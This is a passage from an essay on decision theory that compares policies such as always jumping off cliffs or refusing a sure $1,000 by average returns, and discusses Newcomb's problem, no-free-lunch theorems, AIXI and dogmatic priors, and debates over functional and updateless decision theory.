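If one cliff in a thousand gives a reward, she can expect about 0.001 rewards. If half do, she can expect one, and if 99 in 100 do, she can expect 99.

This gives the commenter's word "quickly" a definite meaning, at least for the cliff policy, if we measure by cliffs faced rather than by time. A follower faces an average of 1 / (1 − p) cliffs, counting the fatal one. If one cliff in a thousand yields a reward, the average is 1.001 cliffs, and 999 followers out of 1,000 die at their first cliff without collecting anything. Someone who lives far from any cliff could still hold the policy for decades without harm.

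Death doesn't change the break-even frequency, because a follower collects an average of p / (1 − p) rewards, each worth G, before she loses L. But it limits how much she can gain. If 95 percent of cliffs pay, someone who could survive her falls and lose $10,000,000 each time would make an average of $450,000 per cliff, or $450 million over a thousand cliffs. A jumper who dies at her first fall collects an average of 19 rewards and then loses the equivalent of $10,000,000, so her average gain can't exceed $9,000,000 however many cliffs she has ahead of her.

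The average can also differ a good deal from what happens to most followers. If 92 percent of cliffs pay, a follower collects an average of 11.5 rewards before the fatal fall, which leaves her $1,500,000 ahead. Yet more than half of followers collect eight rewards or fewer, and only about 40 percent collect the at least eleven needed to come out ahead. A few followers raise the average with very long runs, with about one in 65 collecting fifty rewards or more.

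### Refusing a sure $1,000

The policy "always refuse a sure extra $1,000" sounds foolish, and in ordinary life it would be. If a bank offers customers $1,000 to open an account, with no other conditions, someone with this policy turns the money down and ends up with $1,000 less than if they had accepted.

In Newcomb's problem, the same policy means one-boxing. With the 99 percent predictor, one-boxing averages $990,000 and two-boxing averages $11,000, so the policy gains $979,000 in the favourable scenario. It loses $1,000 in each other choice. The policy breaks even if 1 choice in 980 is a Newcomb problem, because the average gain from that choice equals the total loss from the other 979.

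Nearly every time she turns down free money, she does so for no good reason. She would do better still if she could recognise the ordinary offers and accept them. But if she has to treat all such offers alike, one Newcomb problem in 980 is enough to cover her losses, because she gains far more from that problem than she loses by refusing an ordinary offer. The cliff policy also wins in one unusual scenario and loses elsewhere, but it risks a lot for comparatively little, so it needs nets under ten of every eleven cliffs to break even.

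These figures are illustrative as well, and changing the details of the puzzle moves the break-even frequency a long way. If the predictor is right with probability a, whichever choice the agent makes, the gain from refusing is

(2a − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

With a predictor who is right 60 percent of the time, the gain is $199,000 and the policy breaks even if such predictors appear in 1 choice in 200. At 51 percent, the gain is $19,000 and the break-even frequency is 1 in 20. At 50.05 percent, the gain is zero, so the policy can't make up its losses in ordinary choices however common such predictors are. A smaller prize also raises the break-even frequency. If the opaque box held $10,000 instead of $1 million, even the 99 percent predictor would have to appear in about 1 choice in 10.

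The calculation also treats every dollar as equally valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this complication by stipulating that their dollar figures stand for utility. With real money, $1,000,000 may well be worth less than a thousand times as much to someone as $1,000. If it were worth only a hundred times as much, the break-even frequency would rise to about 1 in 98.

A commenter on LessWrong made a similar point about whole theories, imagining an Omega that gives $1,000 to everyone who subscribes to decision theory A and nothing to anyone else. The commenter argued that in a world with many such Omegas, subscribing to A could be worth it even if it cost up to $100 a day between meetings. The commenter didn't specify how often the meetings would happen, but at $100 a day they would have to be less than ten days apart on average. The commenter concluded that which theory wins depends on the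 world one lives in.

An Omega of this kind fails the usual tests of fairness, but someone who lived among such Omegas would still end up richer by subscribing, because the money counts towards her average return whether or not the problem is fair.

### Means, medians and wins

Besides the average (mean) return, we can judge a policy by its median payoff, which is the middle one when the payoffs are ranked, or by the share of scenarios in which it does better than its rivals. Suppose three market stallholders each sell a fixed line of goods, and five kinds of weather are equally common. Ann sells only electric fans, so she makes nothing unless there is a heatwave.

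| | Snow | Rain | Cloud | Wind | Heatwave | Mean | Median | Days with the best takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | **$200** | $0 | 1 in 5 |
| Ben | $0 | $50 | $50 | $50 | $0 | $30 | **$50** | 1 in 5 |
| Cleo | $10 | $60 | $60 | $0 | $0 | $26 | $10 | **3 in 5** |

Ann has the highest mean, Ben has the highest median, and Cleo beats the other two most often. Someone who says a policy "usually wins" might be describing Cleo, who makes the least money over the year, while "wins on average" should refer to Ann.

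The St Petersburg game separates the mean from the other measures as far as possible. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player receives 2ⁿ units of utility, where n is the number of tosses. Half of all players get 2 units. The expected payoff is infinite, because each further toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every possible length of game adds 1 unit to the total. A player whose policy is to pay 100 units per game comes out ahead only if the first six tosses are all tails, so she loses 63 times out of 64. By the average-return test, her policy still beats refusing to play, and it would at any finite price. *Decision Theory FAQ* reports no agreement about what the paradox reveals. Some people consider it a serious problem for expected utility, and others think it can be explained away.

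One argument for using the mean relies on the law of large numbers. If someone faces the same decision again and again, and always chooses the act with the highest expected utility, she will almost certainly end up better off than if she had chosen any other way. The FAQ gives two objections. Nobody faces the same decision infinitely many times, so it isn't clear why the result of doing so should matter to her. A run of bad luck can also use up everything she has before she has repeated the decision enough times to benefit. If two people with $100 each keep betting $1 on a fair coin, one of them will eventually go broke and have to stop. This is called gambler's ruin, and a fatal cliff is an extreme case because a single loss is enough.

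The objection about repetition matters for the policy of refusing $1,000. Suppose that 1 such choice in 500 is a Newcomb problem, which is often enough for the policy to pass the average-return test comfortably, and that a person faces fifty such choices in her life. Her average gain from the policy is $48,000. But there is a 90 percent chance that she will never meet the predictor and will lose $50,000 by following the policy, so most people who followed it would end up poorer.

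Another argument for the mean doesn't depend on the long run, so it applies even to a gamble someone will face only once. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles obey four axioms, outcomes can be assigned utilities so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This supports taking the mean of her utilities, which may be quite different from the mean in dollars. In the FAQ's example, $1 million is worth 1,000 units to someone with no money, and $3 million is worth 1,500. An even chance of $3 million or nothing has a mean of $1.5 million, but its expected utility is only 750, so she prefers a sure million. If she cares about avoiding ruin, her utilities can reflect that too. The axioms are disputed, but someone who accepts them has a reason to judge a policy by its mean utility even if it loses in most scenarios.

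Counting wins can be very misleading even when the stakes in each scenario are similar. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a common scoring rule gives each player 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The strategy Tit For Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Over 200 rounds against someone who always defects, it loses 204 to 199. Two Tit For Tat players score 600 each against each other. So in a tournament between two Tit For Tat players and one constant defector, the defector wins both of its matches but comes last, with 408 points against 799 for each of the others.

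The pattern also appears in larger fields. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament between 176 strategies, run 50,000 times. The strategy that always defects won about 162 of its 175 matches on average, about as many as any strategy, but none of the 15 highest-scoring strategies was among the 15 with the most wins. The highest-scoring strategy won only about 48 matches. A player can lose every match and still win the tournament if it loses narrowly with good scores while its rivals do badly against each other, as *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) points out.

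Winning a match here means outscoring the opponent, which isn't the same as scoring as much as possible against that opponent. The constant defector scores 204 points against Tit For Tat and wins by 5, but a player who always cooperated would have scored 600 in the same match. Tit For Tat can never outscore anyone, because it defects only after its opponent has. Yet it won both tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, which were decided on average score, according to *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020). It didn't finish first in any of the 50,000 tournaments with the field that Harper and colleagues assembled, which included strategies trained to score well against many of the other entrants.

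## Which problems should the average cover?

The jumpers lost so heavily in these calculations because we assumed that most cliffs are ordinary. Without some such assumption, we can't calculate an average. Suppose only two worlds are possible. In one, anyone who jumps off a cliff gains 1 unit of utility and anyone who stays away gains nothing. In the other, the payoffs are reversed.

| | World that pays jumpers | World that pays cautious people | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 1/4 and 3/4 |
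|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always jump | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Never jump | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the worlds are weighted equally, every policy ties. Anyone who says jumping is worse on average must already think the world that rewards caution deserves more weight. Almost everyone does think so, but because of what they believe about cliffs, which they couldn't have learned from the wording of either policy.

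### No free lunch

Someone might hope to break the tie by learning as she goes. Suppose a settler owns three plots of land in a row, each with or without water under it, so there are eight possible maps. She has time to dig two wells. A sensible plan is to dig at one end first, then in the middle plot if she finds water and at the far end if she doesn't. A perverse plan is to start at the same end but reverse the second choice.

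If the eight maps have equal weight, both plans strike water once on average. Of the four maps with water in the first plot, two have water next door and two have it at the far end. The same is true of the four maps where the first plot is dry. So the result of the first well can't help her choose where to dig the second, whatever her plan.

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a general version of this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If a search method does unusually well on one class of problems, worse results on the other problems offset the gain. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, a later paper, describes a consequence similar to the mirror-image worlds: for every problem on which one method does well, there is another on which any given rival does equally well.

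The theorem has several assumptions:

- The searcher chooses from a finite set of points, and each point has one of a finite set of values.
- The average covers every possible assignment of values to points, with equal weight on each.
- The searcher never examines the same point twice.
- Her score depends only on the values she finds.

The no-free-lunch result depends on its assumptions. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), there are no no-free-lunch theorems for functions of a real number, apart from a few extreme cases. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the result also fails for methods that revisit points, as it would for a settler who sometimes forgot where she had dug and dug there again.

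The theorem also holds for some averages that don't weight every assignment equally. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, report that when the problems on a list are equally likely, all methods tie if and only if shuffling the points of any problem on the list always produces a problem on the list. The settler's eight maps meet this condition, because swapping two plots on any map gives either another of the maps or the same one. If she knew that water always lies under neighbouring plots, her list of possible maps would not meet it, since a shuffle could separate the plots with water. Igel and Toussaint report that hardly any of the possible lists meet the condition, and that the classes of problems people face in practice are unlikely to.

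Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns against treating the theorem as irrelevant to real life. He says that he never meant to recommend equal weights, and that they are a tool for proving things about other weightings. A method's overall performance is the sum of its results on each problem, weighted by that problem's probability, and a policy's average return has the same form. Unequal probabilities might favour the rival method, so it isn't enough to show that the real ones are unequal. Wolpert also proves a second theorem, in which the methods tie again when the average runs over all possible weightings. So the settler must argue that real maps tend to have water in neighbouring plots, and not just that some maps are more likely than others.

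One proposal is to give more weight to problems that a short computer program could generate. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out that weighting all functions equally puts nearly all the weight on functions that look random, since most functions do. The proposed weighting favours functions with some structure, without specifying the kind of structure in advance. Wolpert replies that attempts to refute the theorem in this way merely assume one particular weighting. That is true, but any average requires some weighting, and a preference for simplicity is at least a serious candidate.

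### Every policy wins somewhere

The settler's water stays where it is whatever she does, but benefactors and predictors respond to people. To allow for this, a more general framework has an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, then the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy specifies the agent's next act after every possible history. The reward at step t is multiplied by a discount weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite sum, so rewards far enough in the future matter very little.

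AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, follows the policy with the highest weighted average reward over all environments a computer could simulate. If the shortest program for an environment is K bits long, its weight is 2 to the power −K, so a 10-bit environment has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers have used it as a standard for judging agents that computers can run.

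Hutter had shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion doesn't require choosing weights for the environments, but it can't distinguish AIXI from other policies. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments.

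1. The two policies must lead to different acts at some point. So there is a history h, which followers of either could reach, after which π requires act a and ρ requires something else. Say this happens at step k.
2. Now build an environment μ. It first reproduces the observations and rewards in h. From step k on, it gives reward 1 forever if the agent did a, and reward 0 forever if she did anything else.
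3. Followers of π and ρ collect the same rewards in μ before step k. From then on a follower of π gets every reward and a follower of ρ gets none, so π is ahead by

γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + γₖ₊₂ + … > 0

So ρ does worse than π in μ, which contradicts the supposition. Leike and Hutter call μ a "buddy environment". It is computable even when π isn't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one act.

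For the cliff policy, let h be an uneventful walk that brings the agent to her first cliff at step 3, and let the discount weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. In the buddy environment, anyone who jumps at that cliff gets reward 1 from that step on, and anyone who keeps away gets 0. The jumper comes out ahead by 1/8 + 1/16 + …, or 1/4. So no cautious policy does at least as well as the cliff policy in every computable environment. The commenter on Chappell's post conceded that jumping wins in narrow circumstances, and by the theorem the same is true of every policy anyone could describe.

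The outcome in a buddy environment depends on one act after one history, not on the agent's reasoning, so a person who jumped by accident would do as well as someone following the cliff policy. This makes it a fair problem in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, and Pareto optimality would still fail as a test if we left out unfair problems.

### How weights can favour a bad policy

If the test must use weights, we could at least require it to give every computable environment some weight. Leike and Hutter show that this requirement rules out little by constructing a "dogmatic prior" that meets it but makes AIXI follow any computable policy the designer chooses.

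Start with any ordinary weighting, and write ξ for the mixture of environments it produces. Then add an environment ν, which behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives her reward 0 forever from her first departure. For a small number ε, the new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The threat in ν now has 1/ε times the weight of everything in the original mixture. Suppose ε is 0.001 and an agent is at a cliff's edge. Under the ordinary weights, keeping away has an expected reward of 0.9, and jumping has an expected reward of only 0.002 because it is nearly always fatal.

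- If she jumps, ν and ξ treat her alike, so her expected reward is still 0.002.
- If she keeps away, she gets nothing in ν, which has about 99.9 percent of the weight, and 0.9 in ξ, which has the remaining 0.1 percent. Her expected reward is about 0.0009.

So she jumps. The new weights haven't made jumping any better than it was. They have made everything else look worse.

Learning doesn't help her either. While she follows π, she sees exactly what she would see if ν didn't exist, so she never gets evidence against the threat. Leike and Hutter's construction fails only when π's expected reward under the ordinary weights is ε or less, which means she has almost nothing to lose. The designer can respond by choosing a smaller ε.

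Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by a policy's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. With a suitable prior, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores as close as we like to the maximum. AIXI can score as close as we like to the minimum if it is built with one prior and scored with another.

It is hard to exclude such priors as unnatural. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a dogmatic prior amounts to an odd choice of language, in which the threat has a very short program. We could accept only languages that are easy to translate to and from a standard one, but a dogmatic language can still qualify. With ε at 0.001, it takes at most 10 extra bits to run the ordinary language on the dogmatic one. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends mainly on the length of the policy's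 description, and "always jump" is short. Leike and Hutter add that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard language.

Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of language. If an agent only has to predict a sequence, switching languages changes her number of errors by at most a constant, since she sees the right answer whatever she guessed. An agent who acts doesn't see what would have happened if she had acted differently.

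The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that explores more than AIXI, and its long-run average reward approaches the best still available to it, whatever the prior. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is the right standard. BayesExp has to try things that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful, such as jumping off a cliff to see what happens. The standard also compares an agent only with what is still possible from its current situation. At the bottom of an ordinary cliff, nothing the agent does makes any difference, so it meets the standard perfectly.

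Later work has mostly built on these results. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the dogmatic prior to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture itself. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) uses the results to argue that the intelligence of software is subjective. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for single agents, but accepts that a bad prior can stop it from ever learning to act optimally.

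*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the most favourable account of the weighting by simplicity, defending it as mathematically motivated. It claims only that no other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior, and allows that others may do better in particular environments. This is compatible with everything Leike and Hutter proved. But an agent with a dogmatic prior also does best on average by its own weights, so we can't use the claim to choose the weights.

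### Counting what happens in the actual world

For ordinary purposes, it is natural to weight problems by how often they occur in the actual world, but those frequencies depend on where we count. Worldwide, a great many people have fallen off cliffs and no secret benefactor has turned up, so the cliff policy loses. Suppose, though, that predictors have hung nets under 11 of every 12 cliffs in one valley and nowhere else. If a jump gains $1,000,000 with a net and loses $10,000,000 without one, residents who always jump come out about $83,000 ahead per cliff on average, while anyone who jumps outside the valley can expect to lose. Residents who relied on a worldwide average would wrongly decide not to jump.

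We also have to infer future frequencies from past ones. Wolpert compares two scientists who choose between the same learning methods. Both test each method on data it hasn't seen, but one keeps the method that did best and the other keeps the one that did worst. If every possible world has equal weight, the two scientists do equally well on new cases. Nobody would copy the second scientist, so everyone already accepts some weighting under which past success is a guide to future success, though Wolpert says this weighting is very hard to write down. Counting cliffs improves our initial weights but can't provide them.

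In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objected that whether FDT's followers do better depends on the world they live in. Yudkowsky and Soares had suggested that a parent would be glad to hear that her daughter followed FDT, because its followers get more of what they want. MacAskill replied that if long-dead predictors had filled boxes and he didn't know what was in them, he would hope his daughter followed EDT or FDT. If he knew the contents and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT, since she would then pick up the extra $1,000. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed any other theory.

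*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) revived the objection by imagining a government that tortures everyone who believes FDT. The author added that believing FDT would make him worse off in the actual world, because he enjoys arguing with people who believe it. A reply dismissed such worlds as unfair, since one can invent them against any theory, and said that FDT wins in the fair problems.

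This answers the stake and the torture law, but fair problems need weights too. The machine described earlier simulates a follower of some theory and puts $1,000,000 behind whichever of two doors she doesn't choose. If it simulates a follower of FDT, a visitor who follows FDT gets $999,000 less than one who follows CDT. In Newcomb's problem with a 99 percent predictor, she gets $979,000 more. If the two problems are equally common, the follower of CDT is ahead by $20,000 for each pair. If Newcomb's problem is slightly more common, the follower of FDT is ahead. Since both problems are fair, we would have to know how many machines and predictors there are to tell which theory does better on average.

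MacAskill also argued that none of the three theories would produce the most utility if a person actually used it as a procedure, because nobody could list all possible acts and states of the world before each choice. He follows rough rules instead, and is glad he does. This seems right for people, but it leaves open which theory would do best for someone with unlimited time to think. The answer also depends on what problems that person would face.

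### Using the agent's own credences

An agent can choose without knowing the true frequencies. She can weight each scenario by her credence in it, meaning the probability she gives it on her evidence, as expected utility theory already does. This explains why the cliff policy would be foolish even for someone who lived in the valley with the nets without knowing it.

But credences can also be bad. A person with the dogmatic prior jumps off every cliff, and by her own credences this maximises expected utility. Watching her neighbours walk away from the edge unharmed might help her, but only if she thinks the threat applies to them as well as to her. To criticise her, we have to say that some credences are unreasonable in themselves, and I don't know anyone who would hesitate to say that about hers.

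The average also depends on whether it uses the agent's credences from before or after she makes her observations. Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill in the comments, proposed that an agent should do well by the prior for the decision problem, before she updates on what she observes. He was defending updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT. He considers UDT clearer than FDT on this point. When he says that UDT gets the most utility, he means that it gets the highest expected value by its own prior. He thinks this is well defined for single-player games, but not yet for games with several players or for agents who are uncertain about logic.

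MacAskill objected with an example about choosing a sandwich. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado to hummus, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Choosing by the prior seems to mean choosing avocado, but you should plainly choose hummus.

Demski replied that we should use the prior to score whole policies, which can respond to what you learn. Suppose the prior puts a 70 percent chance on avocado being your favourite and 30 percent on hummus, and that your favourite is worth 1 unit and the other is worth nothing. "Always have avocado" scores 0.7, "always have hummus" scores 0.3, and "taste both and have the one you like" scores 1. So the policy that scores best under the prior has you choose hummus once you know you prefer it. The reply works, and it shows that judging by the prior doesn't mean ignoring evidence. Judging by the prior and judging by updated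 beliefs recommend different choices only when the payoff in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another, as it can when a predictor is involved.

Using a very early prior causes other problems. The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed that people should follow the overall strategy they would choose from their initial credences, before they had any evidence. Greene applied this to Newcomb's problem, interpreted causally. A strategy of one-boxing can bring in the million only if the agent adopts it before the predictor makes its forecast. Whether she should one-box therefore depends on how likely she thinks it is, before she has any evidence, that the forecast is still in the future. With a nearly perfect predictor, one-boxing gains $999,000 if the forecast is still in the future and loses $1,000 if it has already been made, so she should one-box if the probability that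 it is still in the future is above 0.001. Greene doubts that anyone has a definite credence about what time it is before having any evidence.

### Asking how people got into the problem

Demski also made a proposal in response to MacAskill's Bomb case, in which the agent already knows that a very reliable predictor has put a bomb in one of two boxes. He wrote that nobody should state a decision problem without having in mind "a well-specified way to predictably put ...", which he called the problem's construction. He proposed judging agents by how they do across the whole construction, including the branches that the problem statement leaves out.

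Take someone at the edge of a cliff in fog, so that she can't see whether there is a net. A net still means a gain of $1,000,000 and a bare cliff a loss of $10,000,000. In one construction, workers tossed a coin at each cliff and hung a net if it landed heads. Someone who always jumps then loses an average of $4,500,000 per cliff, as before. In another, a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time hung a net for anyone it expected to jump. Now the same policy gains an average of

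0.99 × $1,000,000 − 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $890,000

The view from the edge is the same with or without a net. A problem that described only the view would have no right answer, so Demski's demand seems reasonable, at least when we want to compare policies by their averages. It also makes cheating harder, because an author who wants the cliff policy to win has to say how often its followers find a net, and can't just put one in the story.

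The way a problem is constructed determines how to weight the scenarios within it, but not how to weight that problem against others. If the woman in the fog doesn't know who hung the nets, she needs to know how common each arrangement is. With these figures, jumping is the better policy only if the predictor is responsible for more than about 83 percent of foggy cliffs. We could define a larger problem that includes both arrangements, but we would still have to choose the percentage.

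### Greene's thought experiments

Greene examines problems one at a time, so he doesn't have to ask how common each one is. In each thought experiment, the agent's beliefs about the problem are accurate, and Greene calls this set-up an "experimental resolution" of the problem. He wants the average over many imagined runs of that set-up.

He compares the method to one that the economist Thomas Schelling used for games. In one game, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they name the same one. The usual theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, and people who pick at random win half the time. In practice a large majority say heads, so people who say heads win more than half the time. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find is rational, however they found it. How well such a rule works depends on its surroundings, since "say heads"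 would do badly among people who mostly said tails.

An experimenter has to decide what she is testing. Greene uses a version of Newcomb's problem from Joyce's book, in which a psychologist offers you a $1,000 bill on Monday. The Friday before, he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept it.

| | What the experimenter varies | When the experiment starts | What does better |
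|---|---|---|---|
| Testing acts | Whether you accept the bill | Monday, with the account already settled | Accepting, by $1,000 |
| Testing decision theories | Which theory you use to decide | Before Friday's prediction | A theory that leads you to refuse, by about $999,000 with a nearly perfect psychologist |

Greene thinks this is what people really disagree about in Newcomb's problem. Both experiments measure causes and effects, so someone can favour one-boxing without giving up the idea that only effects matter. In the smoking lesion problem, both experiments favour smoking, because neither the agent's theory nor her act influences the lesion.

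Greene prefers to test theories when the aim is to find out what rational decision-making is. He reasons that if two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd for the more rational one to do worse. Causal decision theorists needn't accept this, since they have always said that rational people do worse in Newcomb's problem. We can learn from the experiments how each theory performs, but not whether a theory's performance is what makes an act rational.

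The choice of starting point also limits what the method can test. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can influence it. Greene says such an experiment would test whatever produced the agent, not her way of deciding. So his causal version of the method does not support one-boxing against some of MacAskill's long-dead predictors.

Greene weights problems again when he considers people with limited time and brainpower. The experimenter stipulates a set of decision problems, an ability and a time limit, and the better theory is the one with the better weighted average across the problems. Greene doesn't say which problems belong in the set or how much each should count. We could often decide this for a particular use. For example, someone choosing a rule for emergency doctors could take the problems and their weights from a hospital's records. But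 there are no such records for decisions in general.

Greene suspects that, for ideal agents, no theory has the best results in every appropriate resolution, just as no act is best in every situation. He therefore makes the weaker claim that the rational act is always the one recommended by whichever theory does best in the resolution at hand. That theory may differ from one problem to the next, so someone who had to choose a single theory for all of them would still need to know how often she would face each problem.

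## Must a theory built for one kind of scenario lose elsewhere?

A follower of the cliff policy loses because she jumps at ordinary cliffs as well as at the few where a benefactor rewards jumping. Someone could instead prepare for a rare benefactor by jumping only where she recognises one. The commenter in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* expected any theory designed for such scenarios to lose quickly, but didn't discuss this option.

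"Jump at every cliff" is an unconditional policy, because its follower jumps whatever she knows about the cliff, while "Jump only where you recognise a benefactor" is conditional. With perfect recognition, a follower of the conditional policy would collect every reward and never fall at an ordinary cliff, so she would do better than people who always jump and people who never do. But real people make mistakes, and someone who wrongly thinks she recognises a benefactor could jump to her death.

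### Jumping only at the right cliffs

Suppose a fraction p of cliffs have a predictor who hangs a net for anyone it expects to jump there. Its forecasts are always right, including its forecasts of who will recognise it. Let t be the probability that the agent recognises the predictor when it is there, and f the probability of a false alarm at an ordinary cliff. Compared with never jumping, the conditional policy gains p × t × G on average and loses (1 − p) × f × L, so it pays when

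p × t × G > (1 − p) × f × L

If t and f are both 1, she jumps everywhere and this is the old break-even formula.

Suppose one cliff in 1,000 has a predictor, jumping gains her $1,000,000 there and loses her $10,000,000 at an ordinary cliff, and t is 0.9. Over a million cliffs, she meets the predictor 1,000 times and recognises it 900 times, which earns her $900 million, enough to cover 90 mistaken jumps. She also passes 999,000 ordinary cliffs, so she comes out ahead only if she jumps at fewer than about one in 11,100 of them.

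| False alarms at ordinary cliffs | Rewarded jumps per million cliffs | Mistaken jumps per million cliffs | Average result per cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 0 | +$900 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 900 | about 50 | about +$400 |
| 1 in 11,100 | 900 | 90 | $0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | −$9,090 |
| Always jumps | 1,000 | 999,000 | −$9,989,000 |

Like a follower of the cliff policy, she breaks even only if there is a net under ten of every eleven cliffs where she jumps. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, more than half of her jumps would be at ordinary cliffs, because there are so many more of those. Getting better at spotting predictors would help her very little. Even if she recognised all of them, she would need a false-alarm rate of no more than one in 9,990 to break even.

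She would also have to know that her false-alarm rate was low enough. She could practise by guessing at each cliff and then asking someone who knows. To be 95 percent confident that her rate was below one in 11,100, she would need about 33,000 ordinary cliffs in a row without a false alarm. The checking would also have to be cheap, because even if she recognised 90 percent of the predictors and never raised a false alarm, she would gain only $900 per cliff. And anyone who wished her harm could learn which signs she looks for and fake them. With stakes like these, the conditional policy can do better in theory and still be a bad idea for nearly everyone.

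The policy of refusing a sure $1,000 works with much less accurate recognition. Suppose 1 choice in 1,000 is a Newcomb problem with the 99 percent predictor. Someone who always refuses then loses an average of $20 per choice compared with someone who always takes the $1,000. Someone who recognises 90 percent of the Newcomb problems could mistakenly refuse 88 percent of ordinary offers and still break even, because a mistaken refusal costs her $1,000, while refusing in a Newcomb problem gains her an average of $979,000.

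### A predictor who pays only for jumping everywhere

Recognizing the predictor doesn't help if it hangs a net only for people who would jump at every cliff, including ordinary ones. A conditional jumper may easily recognize this predictor, but she would not jump at an ordinary cliff, so the predictor hangs no net for her. She can't qualify by deciding to jump at every cliff until she has the money, because the predictor foresees that she will stop.

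To get the reward, she must really become someone who jumps at ordinary cliffs and bear the losses there. This is worthwhile only if there are more than ten such predictors for every ordinary cliff. Otherwise, her best policy is to keep away from all cliffs and go without the reward.

Yudkowsky and Soares would call this predictor unfair because it responds to what she would do in other dilemmas. But we could treat all the cliffs as one large problem. In a footnote, they say they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. Such an agent could compare always jumping, never jumping and jumping only where she recognises an ordinary benefactor, and choose whichever did best on average. If predictors like this one were rare, she would go without their reward, because the only way to earn it would lower her average. Her loss at their cliffs would not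 come from having too narrow a theory.

Some lenders are a little like the demanding predictor, in that they check whether an applicant has paid every past debt, however small. Someone who pays only the debts that matter to him can't get a loan from them, even if he would be scrupulous about repaying it.

### Switching between theories

The act a decision theory favours already depends on what the agent believes about her situation. A follower of EDT or FDT who knows that a reliable predictor hangs the nets at one cliff will jump there and keep away from ordinary cliffs. Neither theory needs a special clause about cliffs to produce this result. A theory built with predictors in mind can therefore still favour caution where there are none, which refutes the commenter's general claim.

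Yudkowsky and Soares note that, since CDT and EDT each lead to the better act in only some dilemmas, a person could in principle beat both by switching between them. For example, she could follow EDT in Newcomb's problem and CDT in the smoking lesion problem, and match FDT's followers in both. They take this as a reason to doubt that either theory is the right account of rationality. They present FDT as a single simple rule that achieves the same results "in a principled and routinized manner", without adjustments for each new problem.

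Someone who cares only about her average return can't object to using different theories in different scenarios just because it is untidy. Doctors prescribe different drugs for different illnesses. But doctors also have ways to tell which illness a patient has, and someone who switches between theories needs a way to tell which theory to use. The rule "use whichever theory does better here" helps only if she already knows which act does better, in which case she doesn't need either theory.

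She could instead base her instructions on some visible feature, such as "follow EDT when there is a predictor, and CDT otherwise". *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) describes a betting case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which this approach goes wrong. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win it.

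- A follower of CDT ignores the announcement, because it has no effect on the game. She backs the Yankees every time and can expect nine wins and one loss, which leaves her $7 ahead.
- A follower of EDT reasons that if she is going to win, a winning bet on the Red Sox pays more, and that if she is going to lose, a losing bet on the Red Sox costs less. She backs the Red Sox every time and can expect one win and nine losses, which leaves her $7 behind.

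Someone who switched to EDT at the sight of a predictor would therefore lose $7, when she could have gained $7 by sticking to CDT. She could instead follow EDT only when the predictor's forecast has settled the payoffs. That rule handles the baseball games and the original Newcomb problem, but it fails in a version where both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Switching between CDT and EDT can't help here, since both lead her to take both boxes once she can see the money. If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, people who would do this nearly always find the million missing and average $11,000, while people who would leave the $1,000 average about $990,000.

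Greene makes the same point about EDT alone. He argues that its followers' success in the original problem doesn't vindicate it, because they don't also succeed in the transparent version.

The switcher can add another clause for transparent boxes, but she has made each amendment only after a problem exposed the need for it. If she had a clause for every known problem, she would handle all of them correctly but still wouldn't know what to do in a new one. Her instructions also wouldn't explain why a predictor should matter in one problem and not in another. If she could explain that in general terms, she would have a single rule and wouldn't need the list.

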